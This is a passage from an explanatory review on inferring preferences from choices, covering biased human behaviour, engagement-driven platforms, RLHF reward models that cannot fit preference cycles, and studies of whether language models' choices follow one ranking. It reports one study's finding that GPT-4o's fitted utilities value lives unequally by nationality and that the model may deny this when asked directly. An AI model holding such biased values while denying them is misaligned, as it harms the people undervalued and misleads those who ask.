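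Results from simulations are more hopeful. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They used simulations because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check whether an inference is right. They measured how much probability an observer gave to the true reward function, out of 64 possible ones, after watching up to 30 actions in small random decision problems.

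An observer who knew the bias could sometimes infer the goals of biased people more easily than those of perfectly rational people. Seven of the eight kinds of bias improved the inference at one strength or more, though many other strengths made it worse. The exception was a bias that made people feel losses more strongly than gains.

A driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver who looked seven steps ahead merged between two cars whether or not they cared much about speed. The observer learned almost nothing from watching this driver, and still gave the true reward function, one of four candidates, a probability of about 25%. A driver who looked only three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. After watching this driver, the observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50%.

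Ordinary noise can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person always takes the better of two options, whether it is better by 1 unit of utility or by 4. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 98% of the time when it is 4, so an observer can infer from the error rate how much the difference matters to them.

When observers treated a biased person as merely noisy, their inferences were often worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their original probabilities. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. An observer who thinks the person can see both will wrongly conclude that the distant reward isn't much larger, leaving the observer further from the truth than before.

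Chan and colleagues also found that a rough model of the bias was often good enough. An observer who knew the kind of bias but misjudged its strength, or who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, usually did better than one who assumed noise. This is compatible with the theorems about tiny errors, because the theorems cover the worst case among all possible reward functions, while the simulations average over a short list that contains the true one. Real cases probably fall between the two, since people rarely have preferences as extreme as −899 and 1,000, but observers don't have a reliable list of 64 possibilities.

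### Platforms that learn from engagement

Websites infer what people want on a much larger scale, usually from clicks and time spent. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) consider a platform that sincerely tries to make its users happy but treats their behaviour as a sign of what they want. They compare the platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

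Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item, such as a post or video, is worth v on average to the reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the chance that the reflective self still has something to gain from the visit is q. The chance that the item triggers the impulsive self, which moves straight on to the next one, is p. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user leaves at the first item that doesn't trigger the impulse. The average number of items in a visit is

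1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the average net benefit to the reflective self is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the part it doesn't. The reflective self foresees all this, so the user stays away if the net benefit is negative. The table shows some results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
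|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As hard to put down as users will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

The users in the second and last rows have the same average visit length, but one group gets a benefit of 10 and the other gets nothing. A platform that sees only visit length can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only p, the content that maximises time spent always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. If it raises p any further, the user quits altogether, so the platform sees engagement rise steadily and then collapse without warning.

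Appealing to impulse can sometimes benefit the user, because content that is hard to put down may also be more valuable. Suppose v rises with p, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. The net benefit then grows from 5 to about 6.5 as p reaches 0.55, and falls after that. Time spent is a good guide to the user's benefit only up to that point.

The decision to visit is more informative in this model, because the reflective self makes it. But a visit shows only that the user expects some benefit, and users in the fourth row still visit for a benefit of 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also make the normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Sugden would presumably object, since he gives neither the voter's nor the shopper's preference more authority. The model is also theoretical, so it shows that harm could arise without greed or carelessness, but not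 how much harm arises that way.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence from a real platform in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared the posts chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm, which selected posts by predicted engagement, with a feed that put the newest posts first, and asked users what they thought of the posts. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose for them.

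The audit shows a gap between what engagement-based ranking selects and what users say they want. An observer who assumed consistent preferences would not expect this gap, but the audit doesn't show that temptation causes it. People may click on a hostile post to find out what others are angry about, or tell researchers that they dislike such posts because that sounds better. A company that earns money from engagement also has reasons to rank by it even if it understands its users correctly.

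Milli and colleagues also examined a ranking based on users' stated preferences. It contained fewer angry, partisan and hostile posts, but may have shown people more of what they already agreed with. They recommend balancing engagement against stated preferences. The right balance depends on how many clicks are lapses, which a platform can't learn from the clicks alone.

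## Training on human comparisons that no single ranking fits

A platform that learns from clicks has to guess which clicks were lapses. Companies that use reinforcement learning from human feedback ask people more directly, by having them compare a chatbot's answers. But this method usually gives each answer a single score, so it assumes that all the choices reflect one ranking.

### One score per answer

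Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe the standard method, which has three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. They then collect comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to read a question and an answer and output a score. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and adjust the scores to minimise the average of

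−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

where r is the score and σ the logistic function. This loss is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the choice that the person made. Finally, developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first stage, called the reference model.

The optimal model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method, uses this formula to avoid training a separate reward model, but it still assumes that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes.

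Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and developers collect equally many comparisons of each pair. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make each answer's predicted number of wins match its actual number. Each answer wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, or half the time overall, so the scores must be equal. The reward model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, which gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, per comparison. Predicting 70% for the preferred answer in each pair would give a loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.611. Collecting more comparisons doesn't close this gap. Because the scores are equal, the last stage leaves the three answers as likely, relative to one another, as they were before developers collected the comparisons.

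The scores also depend on how often people see each pair. If they compare A with B four times as often as either of the other pairs, perhaps because the language model seldom writes C, then A gets the highest score. The reward model then predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that developers may therefore have to train a new reward model whenever the language model starts writing different answers.

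### Cycles without an inconsistent person

Comparisons can form a cycle even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks the answers by accuracy (A, B, C), another by brevity (B, C, A) and another by friendliness (C, A, B). Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A, which is the same kind of cycle as on the company board. If developers collect one comparison each from thousands of people like these, each answer will beat the next in the cycle 67% of the time.

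No mixture of consistent rankings can favour all three steps of a cycle more than two thirds of the time, according to the test that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to gambles. If each step is favoured 70% of the time, at least some people were not following a fixed ranking, provided that the same mix of people judged every pair. If the rates are two thirds or lower, the developers can't tell whether everyone was following one.

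A single pair can be ambiguous too. The table shows three explanations for people picking A over B 70% of the time.

| Explanation | Same person, asked twice, gives different answers | People who say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 70% chance of picking A each time | 42% | 0% |
| 70% of people always pick A and 30% always pick B | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always pick A and 60% have no preference, so they pick at random | 30% | 60% |

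Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference. Such choices can't show whether people disagree because their answers are noisy, because they have stable but different preferences, or because they have no preference. In all three cases, two different people can disagree 42% of the time. To tell the cases apart, developers can ask each person the same question twice and let people abstain. Subtracting the rate at which people disagree with themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other measures stable disagreement, and abstentions show how many people have no preference. Developers need both measures because each case calls for a different response. They can average out noise and personalise for stable disagreement, but if people have no preference, they should ask for more information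 or not force an answer. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, and it assumes that people's second answers don't depend on remembering their first.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that, for most practical learning methods, anonymous data can't show how much annotators differ, but pairs of comparisons from the same person can. Raheja and Pochhi also cite a result that comparisons of two answers can't identify types of annotators, and that developers need rankings of three or more. Rankings can separate the accuracy annotator from the brevity annotator, but they can't show whether either would have chosen inconsistently, because someone who has to put A, B and C in order can't express a cycle.

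### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos and colleagues train a preference model that takes two answers together, instead of scoring each separately, and predicts how often people prefer the first, so it can represent any cycle of preferences. They then treat training as a game between two policies, where a policy gives the probability of each possible answer. Each policy produces an answer, and its payoff is the chance that people prefer its answer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In this game, no other policy beats an equilibrium policy more than half the time.

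In the 70% cycle, a policy that always gives A loses 70% of the time to one that always gives C. No policy can beat an equal mix of the three answers more than half the time. Against the mix, A ties with itself (counted as 50%), beats B 70% of the time and beats C 30% of the time, so it wins 50% of the time on average. The same is true of B and C.

When annotators are almost evenly split, a small change in their preferences can greatly change the policy that reward training produces. Suppose 34% rank by accuracy, 33% by brevity and 33% by friendliness. A then scores slightly higher than B or C, so a policy that maximises reward always gives A. If one person in a hundred switches from accuracy to brevity, it always gives B instead. The Nash policy barely changes, giving A, B and C with probabilities of 34%, 32% and 34% before the switch and 34%, 34% and 32% after it. In reward training, the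 penalty for moving away from the reference model makes the change less abrupt, but it also limits every other improvement.

Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a score. Suppose the current policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each. Against this policy, A wins 50% of the time, B 45% and C 55%, so training makes C more common. More C favours B, and more B then favours A, so the policy may circle the equilibrium without settling. One remedy is to train against an average of all past policies, but storing many copies of a large language model takes a lot of memory.

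Munos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Nash-MD, in which the opponent m is a blend of the current policy and the reference model. At each step, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to

m(y) × e^(η P(y ≻ m)),

where P(y ≻ m) is how often y beats the opponent and η sets the size of the step. The steady pull towards the reference model damps the circling. They prove that the policy approaches the equilibrium of a game that includes a penalty for leaving the reference model, and that its distance from that equilibrium is at most proportional to one over the number of steps. This equilibrium can differ from the equal mix if the reference model strongly favours one answer.

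Munos and colleagues tested several versions of their approach on a text-summarising task, with a large language model as the judge. The best version beat ordinary reward training 59.8% of the time. A policy that trained only against itself won 48.9% of the time, and one that trained only against the reference model won 14.8%, so the choice of opponent clearly matters. They say the experiment doesn't establish that their approach is better, because the two approaches learned from different models of preference and nobody tuned the settings carefully. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible stability problem in simple self-play and proposed a more stable version.

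Even a perfectly trained Nash policy chooses among the three answers with equal probability instead of matching them to different people, so the friendliness annotator gets her least favourite about a third of the time. The policy also doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose one policy's answers have a Bradley-Terry score of 10 40% of the time and 0 otherwise, while another's always score 3. The first has the higher average, 4 against 3, but people prefer the second policy's answer 57% of the time. Whether winning more often or having a higher average score matters more depends on how much a bad answer harms the user.

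### Scores that can go round in a circle

A model that reads answers in pairs needs a lot of computation when there are many candidates, since comparing 100 answers with one another means reading 4,950 pairs. Its prediction can also depend on which answer comes first. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed a general preference model that reads each answer once, as a reward model does, but gives it a list of numbers instead of one score.

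In the simplest version, each answer i gets two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ. The log-odds that people prefer i to j (the logarithm of the chance that they do divided by the chance that they don't) are

s(i ≻ j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ.

Swapping i and j reverses the score's sign, so the two predictions add up to 100%. Mathematicians call such a score skew-symmetric. If every b is 1, the formula becomes aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If we draw each answer's pair of numbers as an arrow from a single point, each answer beats those whose arrows lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. Three arrows of length 0.99, a third of a turn apart, reproduce the 70% cycle almost exactly. With enough numbers per answer, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

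Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic comparisons from ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted every choice correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63% correctly. This confirms that their model can learn cycles, but not that cycles are common in the comparisons developers collect.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two answers higher, average accuracy rose from 74.85% to 82.29% for a model with 2 billion parameters, and from 90.56% to 91.90% for one with 8 billion. These are the best results from four list lengths. Each RewardBench question has one better answer and one worse, so there are no cycles to represent, and the gains probably come from some other aspect of the model's flexibility.

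The more practical test is whether a language model trained on these preferences gives better answers. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each kind of preference and compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval also reports a win rate that corrects for length. The table shows results after three rounds of training with the researchers' own algorithm.

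| Preference model | Win rate | Corrected for length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 2 billion | 44.20% | 42.21% | 2,151 |
| General, 2 billion | 48.25% | 37.74% | 2,582 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8 billion | 38.56% | 40.37% | 1,969 |
| General, 8 billion | 41.54% | 38.98% | 3,249 |

The general model wins more often, but its advantage disappears once the benchmark corrects for length. Training with it may mainly have made the language model's responses longer.

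### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The arrows also cannot always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle, and a fourth answer, D, is better than all three. In the two-number version, the arrows for A, B and C surround the centre, so wherever D's arrow points, at least one of them lies outside the half-turn that D beats. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that longer lists of numbers can solve this for some cycles, but that for any fixed length there is a cycle that cannot be represented together with an answer that beats all its members. This is a serious flaw if, for example, D is the only safe answer.

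They therefore add an ordinary score to the circular one:

s(i ≻ j) = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + c(i, j),

where r is a Bradley-Terry score and c is the skew-symmetric part. Because they limit the size of c, a high enough r always puts D first.

A mathematical result called the Hodge decomposition justifies this separation. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) uses it to split the log-odds for any set of options into a ranked part and a cyclic part. Suppose the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0 for C over A, which means that people pick the first answer in each pair 88%, 73% and 50% of the time. The cyclic part is the average of the three log-odds, which is 1 for each pair. Subtracting it leaves a ranked part of 1 for A over B, 0 for B over C and −1 for C over A, which puts A first and B and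 C level. In the 70% cycle, by contrast, the ranked part is zero for every pair.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same choices puts B above C, because B wins 43% of its comparisons and C only 38%, so it does not recover this ranked part. Okahara and colleagues warn that even a balanced set of comparisons doesn't remove this distortion when the data are wins and losses. They also estimate how certain each part is, so an analyst can report only the rankings the data support. They applied their method to dominance contests between animals, not to language models.

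The hybrid model of Huang and colleagues scored slightly higher than the other models on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark. With 2 billion parameters it scored 57.63%, against 56.40% for the best general model and 55.93% for Bradley-Terry. With 8 billion it scored 70.95%, only 0.85 points above Bradley-Terry, which matched the general model at 70.10%. Removing one of the design's constraints from another version of the same model raised its score by 0.58 points, so part of the hybrid's gain may come from the choice of settings.

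Huang and colleagues also changed how the language model learns from these preferences. It learns only from the ranked part in the first round, and later rounds gradually add the cyclic part. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, this raised the win rate to 46.8%, compared with 42.1% for the general model and 40.9% for Bradley-Terry. On AlpacaEval, a larger language model reached a length-corrected win rate of 52.2%, against 48.8% with Bradley-Terry, so greater length doesn't explain the improvement there. In theory, the cyclic part should average out to zero over all answers, but in a trained model it did not, which suggests that it had absorbed some of the ranking.

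### Modelling several kinds of annotator

If a cycle comes from people who disagree, developers can try to recover each group's ranking instead of representing the cycle. Raheja and Pochhi mention a version of direct preference optimisation that does this by expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each group and refitting each group's preferences, giving more weight to the annotators who are more likely to belong to it.

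For example, suppose the accuracy, brevity and friendliness types are equally common, and everyone follows their own ranking 90% of the time. An annotator picks B over A and then C over A. The probability of these two choices is 0.81 for the brevity type, 0.09 for the friendliness type and 0.01 for the accuracy type, so there is an 89% chance that she is the brevity type. An assistant that used this estimate would give her B, which is much more likely to be her favorite than an answer picked by lottery from the three.

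The method works here because it uses two choices by the same person. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered the preferences of two simulated annotators without knowing who made which choice, but only with a correct assumption about how each annotator chooses. Developers also have to decide how many types to allow, and they can't infer a new user's type because that user has no history. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies mixtures to the choices of language models rather than people.

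### Teaching people to choose as the model assumes

All these methods change the model to fit the people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to fit the model. They taught people a simple delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching its goal. People then compared pairs of short paths.

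There is more than one sensible way to compare two paths. Suppose both take three moves, but the first picks up a coin and ends six squares further from the goal. The first path earns more points, −2 against −3, but the second reflects better decisions because the first vehicle will need six more moves to finish. Most algorithms assume that people judge by the points earned on the path. The researchers tried to steer people towards one rule or the other by showing them the relevant numbers, training them to calculate the numbers, or changing only the question. One group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

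| Intervention | Rule | Did choices fit the rule better? | Rewards learned from the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Points | Yes | Better |
| Showing the numbers | Decisions | Yes | Better |
| Training | Points | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Decisions | Yes | Better |
| Training on a different game | Points | Yes | Better |
| Training on a different game | Decisions | No clear change | Better |
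| Changing the question | Points | Slightly | Better |
| Changing the question | Decisions | Not significantly | Better |

The groups that saw the numbers and their comparison groups had about 40 people each, but the other groups had only nine or ten. In another experiment, where tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, a question meant to steer people towards one rule significantly shifted their choices towards a different one. The researchers suspect that training in the decision rule didn't carry over to a new game because the calculations tired people out. Untrained people's choices in that game fitted the decision rule better than trained people's choices fitted the points rule.

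The third row of the table shows that a better fit does not always mean better data. After training, people followed the points rule more closely, yet the algorithm learned worse rewards from their choices. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of the points rule, which can leave the true rewards undetermined. They could detect the problem only because they had assigned the rewards themselves. Developers who ask people to compare chatbot answers have no true rewards to check against, so they would see the improved fit and might miss the worse rewards. The researchers also excluded comparisons on which people answered "can't tell". This improves the fit but discards the evidence of missing preferences that Saravanan and colleagues recommend collecting.

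Instructions can improve data when everyone agrees on the standard. If annotators are checking medical answers for accuracy, one who rewards friendliness is making an error, and clearer instructions will reduce such errors. But suppose developers told the accuracy, brevity and friendliness annotators to judge only by accuracy. All three would rank A over B over C, the cycle would disappear and a Bradley-Terry model would fit well. The developers would have settled the disagreement when they wrote the instructions, and the data would not show that two of the annotators wanted something else.

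## Whether one utility function describes a language model's choices

Researchers can give a finished chatbot two options and record which it picks, much as developers do with people, then test whether its choices fit one ranking. Yudkowsky predicted that AI systems would look more consistent to people as they became more capable. The best-known study of language models supports this prediction, but later studies have found large inconsistencies, including in recent models from leading companies.

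### Five hundred outcomes, one score each

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug, receiving $5,000, or physicists discovering a new fundamental particle. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 language models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary, and asked each model which it preferred. They collected 20 answers per pair, 10 with the outcomes in each order, and measured the strength of the preference by the share of answers for each outcome.

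There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the study asked about only 9,000 or so, which an algorithm picked as likely to be informative. The study then fitted Thurstone's model to the answers and checked how often the model predicted the majority answer on pairs left out of the fit.

The fit was better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (the correlation was 0.76). The fitted utility function predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out answers. On an average pair of outcomes, GPT-4o picked its more frequent choice 90.3% of the time. Replacing a model's answers with coin flips lowered these figures to 50.3% and 58.7%. (The second figure is above 50% because 20 coin flips seldom split evenly.) Chance therefore cannot explain the ranking in GPT-4o's answers.

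Preference cycles also became rarer as models improved. Mazeika and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle in the largest models. They separately give GPT-4o's rate as a logarithm, −1.61, which would be about 2.5% if the logarithm is base 10, as on their chart.

More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, at its expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The same trend held for uncertain events with no stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

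Choices about time did not follow this pattern. In the first version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum that a model would value as much as $1,000 now. Hyperbolic discounting closely matched GPT-4o's answers, while exponential discounting fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic curve tended to fit more capable models better, although the researchers left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

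A hyperbolic discounter's plans can reverse, as with Nina and the doughnut. The experiment always offered the smaller sum immediately, so the researchers did not observe such a reversal. But if GPT-4o applies the same curve from every date, no single ranking of payments describes its choices over time, and this inconsistency is clearer in more capable models.

### What forced answers and averages can hide

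The models could answer only "A" or "B", so they couldn't directly express a lack of preference. A model that always answered "A" when shown the options in both orders counted as indifferent after the averaging. It may really be indifferent, since repeating the same letter is one of the few ways to express that. But it may also have a habit of picking the first option, or be unable to rank the pair.

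A partial bias is harder to notice. Suppose a model picks X every time X comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. Its average is 70%, the same as a model that picks X 70% of the time in both orders. The Thurstone fit gives both models the same mild preference for X, although the first usually rejects X when it comes second.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, makes a broader criticism. It reports that surveys meant to measure the cultural values of language models gave highly unstable results when the questions were presented in different ways. In a later version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues report a comparison with coin flips that answers the charge that the models' choices are mere noise, but it doesn't show that the same ranking would appear if models could decline to choose.

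The format matters most for the study's more striking claims, such as that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated this by fitting a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utilities of saving different numbers of people from each country. If both countries have the same a, one Japanese life is worth e^(g/a) American lives, where g is the difference between their values of b. With g = 0.23, this is 1.3 lives if a is 1, and 10 lives if a is 0.1. A high exchange rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that it hardly responds to the number of lives. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the model may deny this preference when asked directly.

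### Several rankings in one model

Thurstone's model treats contradictory answers as noise around one set of scores. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young propose that a language model may instead be switching between several rankings. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models judged which of two US cities had more people, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, which of two jokes was funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and with four prompts.

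The researchers measured how far each model fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 65% of the time, the shortfall is 15 points. They compared the average shortfall with the averages in 1,000 simulated data sets, where one ranking, plus noise of the same kind for every item, produced all the choices. The real shortfalls were significantly larger in nearly every case, even when they looked at one prompt and one order at a time, so averaging over orders cannot explain them. Under these controls, the typical excess over the simulations ranged from 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

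A model with only one ranking can still break strong stochastic transitivity if each outcome has its own amount of noise, as Mazeika and colleagues allow. The simulations are also limited because they use each item's average win rate in place of its score, which works best when the scores are close together. But some of the violations are cycles, which Thurstone's model can't produce with any amount of noise. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

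Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of rankings, in which the chance of picking i over j is

P(i ≻ j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ].

For each choice, the language model draws ranking k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ, it then chooses by a fair coin flip. Otherwise, it chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule, using that ranking's scores θ. The coin flip allows for questions on which a model's response describes the choice as random.

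They allowed up to five rankings and calculated the effective number of rankings as exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the weight of ranking k. Two equally common rankings give 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. Four fits, marked with an asterisk, failed the researchers' convergence checks, so their estimates may be unreliable.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
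|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The highest numbers are also less reliable, because in tests on simulated data the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 on the moral dilemmas is close to the maximum, so a few rankings don't describe the model well, but it doesn't necessarily have exactly five.

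One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas. It favoured saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. A similar ranking accounted for 59% of human choices in the same dilemmas, and a ranking that favoured law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors accounted for another 26%.

A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. Denver is the 19th largest US city by population, but DeepSeek-R1 placed it third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its most common one. The model has inconsistent information about Denver's population, and similar confusion about the people or events in a moral question could look like a conflict of values.

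To check that the extra rankings were not just fitting noise, the researchers predicted choices on pairs they had left out. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking. Its advantage was largest on half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent on jokes and cities.

A mixture of rankings does not fully explain the choices. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas, yet its shortfall there was typically 3.3 points larger than in the simulations. Its choices therefore have some structure that neither a single noisy ranking nor the fitted mixture captures. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could also look like several rankings.

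### Prices that depend on the question

Companies have begun to use language models to estimate what a customer would pay, and to choose products based on those estimates. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates agree with one another. They gave six models a short description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item and, separately, how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another.

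Suppose a language model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight X and $500 for flight Y. If X costs $350 and Y costs $420, the traveller gains $50 from X and $80 from Y, so Y's price could rise by $30 before the traveller became indifferent. If the model also estimates that Y would have to be $20 cheaper for the traveller to be indifferent, the traveller should choose Y according to the first estimates and X according to the second.

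Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times and averaged the answers. They then gave the items the dollar values that best fitted all the averages. The table shows the typical remaining error, in dollars and as a share of the listed prices.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) |
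| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) |

The researchers used nine sets of questions, one for each combination of three personal descriptions and three kinds of product. Five of the six models were significantly inconsistent on all nine sets, and Qwen was on four. Some of the error in the table is random variation, which 15 answers are too few to average out. The hotel figures are not directly comparable with the others, because the hotel questions covered only three rooms at different prices.

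Most of the disagreement was between the two kinds of question. Their answers differed significantly in 85% of comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8, 83% for GPT-5.5 and 77% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In most of these cases, both answers still favoured the same offer, or the data could not show that they favoured opposite offers. The answers clearly favoured opposite offers in 12.5% of comparisons for Claude, 2.1% for GPT-5.5 and 8.3% for Gemini.

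Ford and colleagues also checked whether comparing two offers directly gave the same result as comparing them through a third. If B is worth $20 more than A, and C is worth $30 more than B, then C should be worth $50 more than A. The direct comparison of A and C differed significantly from the sum in 69% of cases for Claude and 39% for GPT-5.5, but the differences were generally smaller, and almost none changed which offer ranked higher.

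The models were estimating an imaginary person's preferences, not reporting their own. Ford and colleagues also assumed that a dollar is worth the same to that person at any price, which may be wrong for someone on a tight budget. People give inconsistent answers about what they would pay too, and the researchers did not ask any people the same questions, so their results don't show that models are less consistent than people. But a program that relies on such estimates could recommend a different hotel because its designer phrased a question differently.

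### Ranking moral wrongs

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical wellbeing. The researchers wrote each of the 21 possible pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders. Each model therefore made 12 sets of 21 choices, which gave 60 sets across the five models.

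A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or symbol before it picks one. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly instead of asking the same question repeatedly, so any inconsistency they found was not due to a small sample of answers. They applied three tests to each set of choices.

| Test | Sets that passed (of 60) | GPT-5.2 (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
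| One ranking predicts the likelier answer on every pair | 36 | 10 |
| One ranking predicts every answer with at least 90% probability | 8 | 6 |
| Some mixture of consistent rankings fits the probabilities exactly | 13 | 5 |

There are about 2.1 million ways to choose between the acts in 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them follow a ranking, so random choices would pass the first test about once in 400 sets. With 36 passes, the models' choices clearly have some order. But the four models other than GPT-5.2 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) had only two firm rankings among 48 sets.

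Regenwetter and colleagues applied the third test to people's choices between gambles. A set can fail this test even when its more likely answers contain no cycle.

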